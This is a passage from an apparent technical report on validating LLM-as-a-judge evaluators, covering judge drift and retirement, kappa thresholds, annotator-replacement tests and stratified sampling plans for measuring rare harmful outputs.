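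Thirty of the 43 confirmed flags are also fairly mundane, concerning responses that were cut off or malformed. Without the two evaluators that found those, 13 of 58 flags (22%) were correct.

The 49% doesn't carry over directly to live traffic either. Rohlfs and colleagues designed the test cases to be risky and say that real failures are too rare in ordinary use to measure directly. Rarer failures would lower the precision, though ordinary messages might trigger fewer false alarms. The researchers also used the same test cases to choose the final settings, so the new evaluators would probably do somewhat worse on unseen cases.

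A judge can reduce false alarms by flagging less, so it matters how many failures the new evaluators miss. Rohlfs and colleagues checked this with 570 synthetic severe failures, 12 to 79 for each evaluator. The new versions caught all of them, while the old versions had caught between 73.3% and 100%, depending on the evaluator.

This shows that the evaluators still react to blatant failures. It is weak evidence about subtler ones, because the team kept only cases that people and several language models agreed were clear failures. The team also chose safety-critical evaluators only if they caught every severe case. With only 12 cases, a perfect score is compatible with a true capture rate as low as 73.5%.

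Requiring every run to fail a response makes subtler failures harder to catch. If a judge recognised such a failure 80% of the time and its runs were independent, five runs would all recognise it only 33% of the time. The actual drop is probably smaller because the runs tend to agree. MagicSchool also records split verdicts for lower-priority review.

MagicSchool has no comparison group, so we can't tell from its results what would have happened without the changes or which change was worth making. The analysts' queue doesn't include failures the evaluators missed, and MagicSchool relies partly on users to report those. To measure the effect of the changes on live traffic, the company could keep the old evaluators running on a random share of it and have people label random samples of both passes and fails.

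### TruthfulQA's judge and its replacements

*TruthfulQA* (2021) is a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Its original judge, GPT-judge, is a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion weights, fine-tuned to label answers true or false. The training data were about 6,900 reference answers and 15,500 human-labeled model answers.

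To see how GPT-judge would handle new generators, the researchers retrained it without one model family at a time and tested it on that family's answers. Accuracy ranged from 79.8%, for GPT-3 with a prompt that produced long answers, to 96.2%. Every question appeared in the training data, so the test did not cover new questions.

GPT-judge was also right on 89.5% of a human participant's answers. *TruthfulQA* presents this as evidence that the judge generalises, but 94% of the participant's answers were true, so calling every answer true would have been more accurate. The judge tended to reject long or qualified answers even when they were true. The best model in the study gave true answers only 58% of the time, so this weakness would matter more as models became more truthful and wrote longer answers.

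GPT-judge's limited training data became a problem within months. *WebGPT* (2021), which tested a version of GPT-3 that could search the web, used GPT-judge to score ordinary GPT-3's answers but had people score its own model's answers, which were too unlike the judge's training data.

Other teams kept using GPT-judge, but they had to make their own copies. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned one through OpenAI's service with the published data and settings. OpenAI then retired the base model, which it sold as Curie. A post on OpenAI's user forum, *Old models are already gone*, quotes a company email that lists Curie among the models that would shut down on 4 January 2024. OpenAI told developers who wanted to keep using fine-tuned models to train replacements on newer models.

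Several replacements now exist, and their scores aren't interchangeable. *Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025) translated the benchmark into four other languages and compared six judges with human labels on 400 answers in each language. The table gives kappa for an existing Llama judge and for the best of the paper's own judges.

| Judge | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
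|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, trained on English | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on all five languages | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The two judges are about equally good in English, but the Llama judge is of little use in Basque. A team that checked the Llama judge only in English would have missed this. Calvo Figueras and colleagues chose the Gemma judge because it agreed best with these same human labels, so its kappas are probably a little high.

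The benchmark also labels whether an answer is informative, because "I have no comment" counts as true. Judges trained to predict this label worked well on a base model, where the best had a kappa of 0.78. On models trained to follow instructions, their agreement with people was very low, and many judges didn't find a single uninformative answer. These models rarely gave one, which lowers kappa, but such a judge still can't be trusted to find the few that occur.

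*Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer* (2024) reports apparently higher accuracy for another replacement, MM-Judge, at 91.8% on truthfulness and 97.5% on informativeness. The informativeness figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many test answers were informative. MM-Judge rated 98.4% of GPT-4's answers informative, and if the test answers were similar, a judge could score about as well by rating every answer informative.

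### Perspective API's changing scores

GPT-judge disappeared, but Jigsaw kept its toxicity classifier, Perspective API, running under the same name while retraining it. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis et al., 2023) measured the effect by rescoring old texts. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, 21,744 prompts counted as toxic under the published scores, which date from 2020 or earlier, but only 11,676 did when rescored in February 2023. That is a drop of 46%, though the paper reports 49%.

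The change also affected rankings. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored 37 models' outputs for toxicity on HELM, a benchmark that adds new models over time and had then been running for only about six months. The toxic share changed for 13 models, but 24 models moved in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd because its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Many models had such similar toxic shares that small changes in the judge reordered them.

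Comparisons between methods had the same problem. Researchers who publish a new method for making models less toxic often copy older methods' scores from earlier papers. The published average worst-case toxicity of one such method, UDDIA, was 33.2%. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts a few months later, the figure was 23.6%. A new method could therefore appear to beat an old one just because a later version of Perspective API had scored it.

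The rescoring used no new human labels, so it doesn't show which version was more accurate. Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain, since slurs and coded language change, but researchers couldn't choose a version or find a full list of updates. Hartmann and colleagues also cite evidence that the service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation. A judge with such a limit leaves more of each output unscored as generators write longer answers, even if its weights never change.

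As of early December 2026, Perspective API will close in less than a month. After that, nobody will be able to get a Perspective score for a new model's output. Its closing notice offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can run a new classifier on the same texts and compare the results. They will have to fetch the texts from the original datasets, and some may no longer be available.

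Switching to another company's service could lead to the same difficulty. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI's moderation service offers a single "latest" version, which can change without the user doing anything.

### When the model behind a prompted judge changes

Prompted judges can change even more abruptly. At MagicSchool, a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual accuracy evaluator, which cut the evaluator's pass rate from 97% to 11% in one day. The team had to spend time establishing that the responses hadn't suddenly become false.

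A drop of 86 points is easy to notice, but a change of two or three points could be mistaken for a real change in the product. It would also be large enough to reverse a comparison between similar models.

Fixing the model version prevents silent upgrades, but only until the company withdraws that version. OpenAI's schedule retires GPT-5-mini on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027. This affects several judges whose accuracy researchers have measured carefully, including Souly and colleagues' rubric judge for jailbreaks, which ran on GPT-4o mini. Becker and colleagues' hate speech labels came from GPT-5-mini. The published error rates are for those models, so anyone who runs the same prompts on a replacement has to measure the errors again.

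OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but it lists notice dates for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months before shutdown. It retires fine-tuned versions along with their base models. From 6 January 2027, customers will no longer be able to start new fine-tuning jobs themselves, which will make it harder to rebuild a judge like GPT-judge on its platform.

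### Telling a changed judge from changed outputs

When a judge's flagged rate moves, either the judge or the outputs may have changed. A team can separate the two if it has kept the old outputs. Let $f_t(v)$ be the share of month $t$'s outputs that version $v$ of the judge flags. Then

$$f_2(v_2) - f_1(v_1) = \big[f_1(v_2) - f_1(v_1)\big] + \big[f_2(v_2) - f_1(v_2)\big]$$

The first bracket compares the two versions on the same outputs, so it measures the change in the judge. The second compares the two months' outputs using the new version.

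Suppose a judge flagged 3% of October's outputs and a new version flags 9% of November's. The team runs the new version on October's outputs, and it flags 8%. Five points of the six-point increase come from the change of judge, and one comes from the change in outputs. The team doesn't need access to the old version, because its scores are already on file. For benchmarks like HELM, Pozzobon and colleagues similarly recommend rescoring a fixed set of texts whenever a new model is added, and rescoring every model if the results have changed.

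Human labels on the fixed set show whether the new version is better or worse. Explaining the remaining point still requires fresh human labels, since it could come from a real increase in failures or from a new style that the judge misclassifies.

Netflix checks its judge against human verdicts on fresh outputs every week. According to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese summary of a Netflix blog post from October 2026, a language model writes short explanations of why a viewer might like a title, and a prompted judge passes or rejects them. The system produced hundreds of thousands of explanations a week during a trial of about a month. People rescore about 300 a week, and if the judge has drifted from their verdicts, Netflix retunes it. A person must approve any change to the judge's scoring rules, and the team can quickly restore the previous version.

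If the judge agrees with people about 90% of the time, a random sample of 300 has a margin of error of roughly 3.4 percentage points. Netflix would notice a sudden, large drop in agreement within a week but might need months of samples to detect a slow decline. FORSMILE notes that Netflix published no figures on results such as viewing, so the account describes a sensible procedure but doesn't show how well it works.

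Google published guidance on auditing prompted judges in October 2026. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises its three parts. Teams should score the same output several times to see whether the verdict is stable. They should compare the judge with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance, such as kappa. They should also use several judges, either giving each a single criterion or running at least two different models on the same output.

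The advice on human comparison is the best supported of the three. Stability is worth checking, but MagicSchool's repeated runs show that a judge can be consistently wrong. Google also suggests that disagreement between models can reveal a deteriorating judge without immediate human review. This check would probably have flagged MagicSchool's factual accuracy evaluator on the day of the upgrade. It works less well for errors that the models share, which Hossain and colleagues found to be common even among models from different companies.

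### Who controls the weights

In the cases here, whether a judge stays fixed depends more on who controls its weights than on whether it is a trained classifier or a prompted model.

| | Evaluator has the weights | Company has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained or fine-tuned judge | *HarmBench* judge: same weights, newer outputs | GPT-judge: withdrawn. Perspective API: retrained, now closing |
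| Prompted judge | An open model such as Qwen-3 14B with a fixed prompt | MagicSchool's evaluators: one changed overnight after an upgrade |

Evaluators who have the judge's weights on their own machines can reproduce old scores for as long as they can run the model. Their main task is to check the judge against new outputs. If it is less accurate on these, a trained judge needs new labels and another round of training. Singh and colleagues gained about 4 points on average in maths this way. A prompted judge may need only new instructions or examples, though the new version still needs validating.

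With a company's model, the evaluator must do all of this and also repeat the validation whenever the model changes, even if the outputs being judged haven't. In return, the judge may improve without new training data. MagicSchool considered fine-tuning an open model but decided the benefit was too uncertain to justify the initial cost. It also chose to run one model repeatedly instead of combining several, partly because that made it easier to switch to new versions.

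## How much agreement with human raters to require

A team that builds or changes a judge has to compare it with human labels and decide whether it agrees with them well enough. Researchers have borrowed cut-offs for this decision from medical statistics, content analysis and educational testing. More recent tests compare how well the judge agrees with people to how well people agree with each other.

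### The conventional cut-offs

The best-known labels for kappa come from a 1977 paper by Richard Landis and Gary Koch. They called values up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) applies these labels to language-model judges. Landis and Koch called the divisions arbitrary and didn't tie them to any particular use.

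Klaus Krippendorff, who developed the alpha coefficient for content analysis, advised researchers to rely on labels with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from labels with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.80. He also thought the standard should depend on how much harm a wrong conclusion could do. His thresholds are for human coders who apply the same written rules, and they test whether other people could reproduce the labels. Two raters who make the same mistakes can still have a high alpha.

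In educational testing, David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer proposed a rule in 2012 for programs that mark essays. The program's scores must reach a quadratic-weighted kappa of at least 0.70 with human scores, and that kappa must be no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two human markers. Quadratic weighting penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so it makes no difference when there are only two labels. The average machine score must also lie within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score, which catches a program that ranks essays well but marks them all too generously.

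### Why one cut-off fails

Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and change only how common harmful outputs are.

| Prevalence | Accuracy | Kappa | Landis and Koch | Krippendorff | Floor of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 0.85 | Almost perfect | Reliable | Pass |
| 20% | 94.0% | 0.82 | Almost perfect | Reliable | Pass |
| 10% | 94.5% | 0.74 | Substantial | Tentative | Pass |
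| 5% | 94.8% | 0.61 | Substantial | Too low | Fail |
| 2% | 94.9% | 0.40 | Fair | Too low | Fail |

(Krippendorff's limits are for alpha, which is almost the same as kappa here.) The judge makes errors at the same rates in every row. Kappa falls because, with prevalence $\pi$, flagged rate $f$ and Youden's $J$,

$$\kappa = \frac{2\pi(1-\pi)J}{\pi(1-f) + (1-\pi)f}$$

As $\pi$ approaches zero, kappa does too, because its numerator approaches zero while its denominator approaches the false alarm rate of 0.05. The low kappa at 2% prevalence correctly indicates that most of the flags are wrong, but it doesn't mean the judge has got worse. A team could raise kappa to 0.85 by testing the same judge on a set that is half harmful, but that figure would be of little use for predicting agreement on live traffic.

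Judges with the same kappa can also make very different errors. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, a judge that correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 45 has a kappa of 0.74, and so does one that correctly flags 65 and wrongly flags 6. The estimated harmful rate is 13.5% with the first judge and 7.1% with the second.

The cut-offs would have been misleading in *Remembering More, Risking More*, an audit of an AI assistant. Calculated from the paper's published counts, the judge's kappa was 0.78 on responses without memory and 0.67 on responses with memory. Both values are "substantial" and above Krippendorff's lower limit, yet the judge's errors nearly doubled the measured effect of memory, because its specificity fell from 95% without memory to 83% with it. The judge would have failed the floor of 0.70 on the responses with memory, but only if someone had calculated kappa for them separately,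 since kappa over both sets together was 0.72.

Comparing the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other solves part of the prevalence problem. If two people each had the same error rates as the judge in the table and made their errors independently, the kappa between them would be 0.72 at 50% prevalence and 0.23 at 2%. The judge's kappa with either of them would be the same, so the judge would always meet Williamson and colleagues' limit on the gap, but at 2% it would still fall below the floor.

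### Judge's Verdict and its two-step rule

Han and colleagues built a test that compares language models with human raters. Three experts marked 1,994 answers to questions about documents as wrong, partly right or right, by comparing them with reference answers. The average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.801. Fifty-four language models then did the same task.

In the first step, a judge's scores must have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average scores, and 36 judges met this condition. The second step compares the judge's average kappa with the experts' kappas:

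$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

A judge reaches the top tier if $z$ is above −1. Of the 27 that did, Han and colleagues call 23 "human-like" and the four with $z$ above 1 "super-consistent". They leave open whether those four are more reliable than a typical expert or ignore subtleties on which experts reasonably disagree.

The first step did not change the result, because every judge it removed had a $z$ of −2.38 or lower and the second step would have removed it anyway. Han and colleagues are right that correlation misses a judge that is always too harsh, but that is a reason to use kappa alone.

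The second step is weak because $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ is the standard deviation of only three numbers, the kappas for each pair of experts. If those were nearly identical, almost any judge would fall outside the range. The published values of $z$ also don't follow from the printed formula. Llama 3.1 70B has a kappa of 0.798, below the experts' 0.801, but a $z$ of +0.61. Qwen2.5 32B passes with a kappa of 0.753, while Mixtral 8x7B fails with 0.754. Han and colleagues explain that the human average varies with the judge in the group, but their formula for that average includes only pairs of experts.

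Mixtral 8x22B came first, but it had also written some of the answers, and the study didn't test whether it favoured its own.

The published kappas make it possible to apply the other standards to the same 54 judges.

| Standard | Judges that pass |
|---|---|
| "Substantial" (0.61 or more) | 50 |
| Krippendorff's lower limit (0.667) | 46 |
| Floor of 0.70 and at most 0.10 below the experts | 43 |
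| Top tier of *Judge's Verdict* | 27 |
| Krippendorff's upper limit (0.80) | 5 |

Even the experts only just reach 0.80. The choice of standard therefore matters more here than most differences between judges, and none of these standards depends on what the judge will be used for.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) compare a judge with human raters using a formal hypothesis test. The test requires at least three human raters and a random sample of outputs. They recommend 50 to 100 outputs, with a minimum of 30 for the standard version of the test.

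The test leaves out one rater at a time. For each output, it compares how many of the remaining raters agree with the judge and how many agree with the rater who was left out. Let $\rho^f$ be the share of outputs on which the judge does at least as well as that rater, and $\rho^h$ the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both. The hypotheses are

$$H_0: \rho^f \le \rho^h - \varepsilon \qquad\qquad H_1: \rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$$

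The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper the judge is than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. A paired t-test gives a p-value for each rater, corrected for testing several raters at once. The winning rate is the share of raters for whom the test rejects $H_0$, and the judge passes if this rate is at least 0.5.

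Suppose a judge and a rater tie on 80 of 100 outputs, the judge does better on 8, and the rater does better on 12. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.88 and $\rho^h$ is 0.92. With an allowance of 0.2 the judge clearly wins (p is about 0.0003), but with 0.1 it doesn't (p is about 0.09). A judge can therefore "win" against a person who did better, and the same verdicts can pass or fail depending on whether the raters count as experts. In the study's data, nearly every judge failed with an allowance below 0.05, and nearly all passed with one above 0.3.

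The recommended allowances are also largest where the human labels are most reliable. That makes sense if the aim is to save experts' time. For a safety judge, it seems better to base the allowance on the harm a wrong verdict could do, which Calderon and colleagues accept as a possible reason for choosing a different value.

The test covered six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one kind of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the source of the claim that a language model judges as well as a person. GPT-4o's winning rate there was zero with a basic prompt, perhaps partly because each expert had labelled only about 82 pairs.

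Results also differed between criteria within a dataset. On photos of skin lesions, all the models tested passed for colour features but had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders. On a set of replies to queer teenagers, all six models passed for sensitivity but failed on the same four of the other nine criteria. A judge can therefore pass on its overall score and still do badly on an individual criterion.

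The standard version of the test has a serious flaw when one label is rare, because it can pass a judge that never gives that label. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that always gave the top score would pass on one criterion in a set of summaries, where people gave that score 89% of the time. The problem would be much worse for harmful outputs. If raters agree that 4 of 200 outputs are harmful, a judge that calls everything harmless ties with each rater on 196 and loses on 4, so it passes easily with any of the recommended allowances. Calderon and colleagues offer a version that gives rare labels more weight, and a team that screens for rare failures should use it.

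### A newer version of the test

The same three researchers and others published a successor in November 2026. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, drop the requirement that the same people label every output. The new test repeatedly draws a random set of outputs with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the judge's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. With $R_h$ for the all-human alpha and $R_m$ for the mixed one, the judge passes if

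$$R_m - R_h + 0.1\,(1 - R_h) > 0$$

in at least 95% of the draws. If people have an alpha of 0.70, the judge may lower it to 0.67, and if they have 0.90, only to 0.89. The allowance thus shrinks as people agree more. Alpha also corrects for chance, so the judge that calls everything harmless no longer passes. In the example with 4 harmful outputs in 200, it would lower alpha from 1 to 0.49.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%) with a prompt that asked for reasoning first, and in 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each combination. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. Every model passed on one set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on four other datasets, including one on hate speech.

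One image dataset had known correct labels, so it could be used to check the test itself. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person, 8 passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Judges that passed the test with 300 items often passed with about 100 too. In simulations with 100 items, 88% of the judges that were truly better than people passed, compared with fewer than 5% of those that were worse.

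Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when the human raters' own alpha is at least 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can pass when the human alpha is below 0.1. This minimum is far lower than Krippendorff's 0.667 because the test concerns only whether the judge can stand in for one more person. If the human labels are mostly noise, replacing one rater does little harm, but the labels are still mostly noise, so a pass is meaningful only alongside the human alpha. The test also cannot detect a mistake that people and the judge share, such as trusting a fluent wrong answer.

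### How much agreement varies between tasks

A judge's success on one task is weak evidence that it will succeed on another. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models' judgments with human labels on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets. The table gives some of GPT-4o's results. The last column shows how well a single person agreed with the combined human label, where the data allowed an estimate.

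| Task | GPT-4o's kappa | One person's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, ordinary pairs | 0.84 | |
| Following instructions, misleading pairs | 0.58 | |
| Factual consistency of summaries | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Type of reasoning used | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Quality of replies in topical chats | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of medical answers | 0.01 | |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | −0.24 | 0.27 |

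GPT-4o judged summaries almost as well as a person but was almost useless on topical chats, so its average kappa of 0.28 doesn't reflect its performance on either. On chatbot safety its kappa was below zero, which means it tended to give the opposite label from the human raters. Low agreement among the humans can't explain that, but the prompt or the coding of the labels might. Bavaresco and colleagues also replaced invalid answers with random labels, which lowers agreement on safety tasks because models often declined to give a judgment.

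All the models agreed more with human raters on human-written text than on machine-written text. Bavaresco and colleagues suspect that models favour machine-written text. But the two kinds of text came from different tasks, so the machine-written items may have been harder to judge.

These models date from 2024, but Omar and colleagues' results show that success still depends heavily on the task. A published kappa can help a team choose which judge to try first, but it can't replace a check on the team's own outputs.

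### Stable scores don't mean agreement

Running a judge several times to see whether its scores are stable is much cheaper than hiring raters. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested whether stable scores are a sign of quality, using 300 answers from GPT-2. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100, and two judges scored it three times.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
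|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overscoring | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The more stable judge was less accurate. Disagreement among the human raters can't explain the judges' low correlations with them, because the average correlation between two raters was 0.967. The two judges also correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than either did with the human raters.

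Both judges are small and old by current standards. GPT-2's answers are mostly poor, and such a narrow range of quality tends to lower correlations. So the correlations may be lower than they would be with better judges and generators.

Some judges fail even the easier test of scoring consistently across runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier found in *Rating Roulette* that judges' scores varied so much that in the worst cases they were almost arbitrary. Testing for consistency can at least rule such judges out.

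### When people disagree with each other

Most studies turn several human ratings into one label by majority vote. This gives a 2–1 split the same weight as a unanimous vote. It also makes a judge's accuracy hard to interpret, since individual raters sometimes differ from the majority. A judge that matches the majority 80% of the time may do so more often than a typical rater on one task and less often on another. Reporting agreement separately for outputs where raters were unanimous and outputs where they split would show whether the judge errs on clear cases.

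The Alternative Annotator Test doesn't solve this problem. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with categories, a judge that always predicts the majority vote gets the highest possible score. Such a judge never represents a minority view. Omar and colleagues found a possible case of this in a dataset on chatbot safety, where four models passed with all raters pooled. When the test required a pass in each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. Data that are too noisy can also cause a failure, so this result doesn't prove that the three models misjudge that group's views.

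A rater may find more than one label defensible for the same output. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how forcing raters to choose one distorts validation. In a set of 100 replies, for example, 70 might be clear and 30 might reasonably be called toxic or non-toxic. Judge A labels every clear reply correctly but calls the other 30 toxic, while the raters, forced to choose, call them non-toxic. Judge B gets 20 clear replies wrong but happens to match the raters on the other 30. Judge B agrees with the raters on 80% of the replies and Judge A on 70%, so a standard validation would pick Judge B, even though only Judge B gave any indefensible labels.

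Guerdan and colleagues' remedy is to have raters mark every label they consider reasonable. The final version of their study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen by forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with the fuller ratings. The typical gap was smaller, and the researchers' measure of performance probably favours their own method because it is based on the same view of the ratings. Still, adding a "both are reasonable" option takes little extra work and shows where a definition is unclear.

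The choice of raters also matters. On tasks with graded scores, Bavaresco and colleagues found that every model agreed better with non-experts than with experts, though the expert and non-expert labels came from different datasets. They speculate that non-experts and models may both rely on surface features. A team that wants a judge to apply medical or legal standards should validate it on experts' labels, because agreement with crowd workers could overstate how well it applies them.

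If only one expert is available, Calderon and colleagues suggest testing whether the judge or a group of non-experts matches that expert more closely. They warn that weak non-experts would make the judge look good.

### What each use requires

How closely a judge needs to agree with human raters depends on the decision it supports. The requirements here are inferred from the arithmetic of error rates, not taken from published standards.

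At 2% prevalence, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 overestimates the rate by 4.7 percentage points if its raw flagged rate is used as the estimate. With the same sensitivity, it would need a specificity of about 0.988 to keep the error within one point. A team that corrects the rate with prediction-powered inference doesn't need to require a minimum level of agreement, because a poor judge then only makes the estimate less precise.

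When a judge is used to rank generators, an error that is the same for every generator leaves their order unchanged, but errors that differ between generators can distort the ranking. At low prevalence, a 3-point difference in specificity shifts the measured gap between two generators by nearly 3 points. Measuring that difference to within 2 points takes about 900 labelled harmless outputs from each generator if specificity is around 0.95, so confirming a small gap between generators takes many labels.

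**Flagging single outputs.** Precision and sensitivity matter here, at the prevalence expected in use. At 2% prevalence, the same judge has a precision of 27%. That may be fine if a person reads every flagged output, since about one in four would be harmful. If flagged outputs are blocked automatically, the team might want a precision of 80%, which requires a specificity of 99.5%. Showing that a judge has this specificity requires testing it on about 600 harmless outputs with no false alarms.

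### A validation plan with numbers

Current checks are often too small for such decisions. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used GPT-5-nano to compare models' answers and summaries. They validated it on 60 answers from each of two question-answering forums, with three raters per answer. The judge agreed with people 62% to 80% of the time, and people agreed with each other 69% to 77% of the time, which they call comparable. But with 60 items, an agreement of 70% has a margin of error of roughly 12 points, so the judge could be noticeably worse than a person. They also used the judge to score summaries, though they had validated it only on answers.

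The following plan is for a team that wants to measure a judge on 50,000 outputs from one generator, about 2% of them harmful. The plan uses standard sample-size formulas, but the order of its steps and the way it divides the labels are inferences, and nobody has tested the plan as a whole.

The team first fixes the definition, the judge's version, the prompt and the threshold, and writes down how large an error it can accept. It must then run the final check on labels that nobody used to tune the judge.

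Three people then independently label about 150 outputs, roughly half of which seem harmful, and may mark an output that could reasonably take either label. If two people have a kappa of 0.80, its margin of error is about 0.10, which is as large as the gap that Williamson and colleagues allow. Halving the margin takes 600 outputs. Labeling 150 is therefore enough to find problems with the definition, but not to certify that a judge is as good as a person.

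For overall accuracy, a random sample can be small. If accuracy is about 90%, a margin of 5 points requires

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.90 \times 0.10}{0.05^2} \approx 139$$

labels. But at 2% prevalence, 139 random outputs contain about three harmful ones, far too few to measure sensitivity. Finding 100 harmful outputs at random would take about 5,000 labels.

Stratified sampling reduces this number. The team divides the outputs into groups, labels a larger share of the outputs in groups that probably contain harmful ones, and weights each label by the number of outputs it represents. In this invented example, the middle group contains outputs that the judge passed but scored close to the threshold, or that a second method flagged.

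| Group | Outputs | Labelled | Harmful among these | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,350 | 400 | 107 | 8.4 | 896 |
| Passed, but doubtful | 2,000 | 400 | 16 | 5.0 | 80 |
| Passed, all others | 44,650 | 1,500 | 1 | 29.8 | 30 |
| Total | 50,000 | 2,300 | 124 | | 1,006 |

The estimated prevalence is 1,006/50,000, or 2.0%, and the estimated sensitivity is 896/1,006, or 89%. The estimated specificity is 95%. Without the weights, it would appear to be 87%, because the labelled sample heavily overrepresents the judge's false alarms.

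The team needed fewer than half of the 5,000 labels and found more harmful outputs. Souly and colleagues paid $1.84 per response for ratings by five people. At that rate, the labels would cost about $4,200 instead of $9,200.

The result is uncertain because the estimate for the last group depends on a single harmful output. The data are compatible with about 140 harmful outputs in that group instead of 30, which would lower the judge's sensitivity to 80%. If the team had labelled only 400 outputs from this group and found none harmful, sensitivity could have been as low as 68%. Measuring sensitivity still requires labelling many outputs that look harmless.

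If the outputs come from several generators, the team needs separate error rates for each. If 2,300 labels per generator are too many, 100 harmful and 200 harmless outputs from each would give margins of error of about 6 points for sensitivity and 3 for specificity. The team could then detect a serious difference between generators, but could not reliably rank generators with similar error rates. The team should publish both error rates with their intervals, the prevalence in the sample, and the agreement between human raters, so that readers can work out how the judge would perform at another prevalence.

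### When to validate again

Which steps the team has to repeat depends on what changed. These steps are also inferred from failures found in audits and in long-running judges.

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New judge model, prompt, examples or threshold | Run the new version on the labelled outputs, and label fresh ones if anyone tuned it on the old ones |
| New generator, topic, language or output format | Label fresh outputs and measure the error rates again |
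| New definition | Have people relabel the old outputs before testing the judge |
| Flagged rate moves for no known reason | Rescore a fixed set to see whether the judge changed, then label fresh outputs |

Regular checks are also worthwhile when nothing seems to have changed. If a judge's accuracy is known to be 90%, about 70 randomly chosen outputs are enough to detect a drop to 80% four times out of five. Detecting a drop to 87% that often takes about 670.

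Overall accuracy is the wrong measure for rare failures. When 2% of outputs are harmful, a judge's accuracy would fall only from 94.9% to 93.1% if it stopped catching them altogether. The regular sample therefore has to include enough recent harmful outputs, some of them found without the judge, to show whether the judge still catches them.
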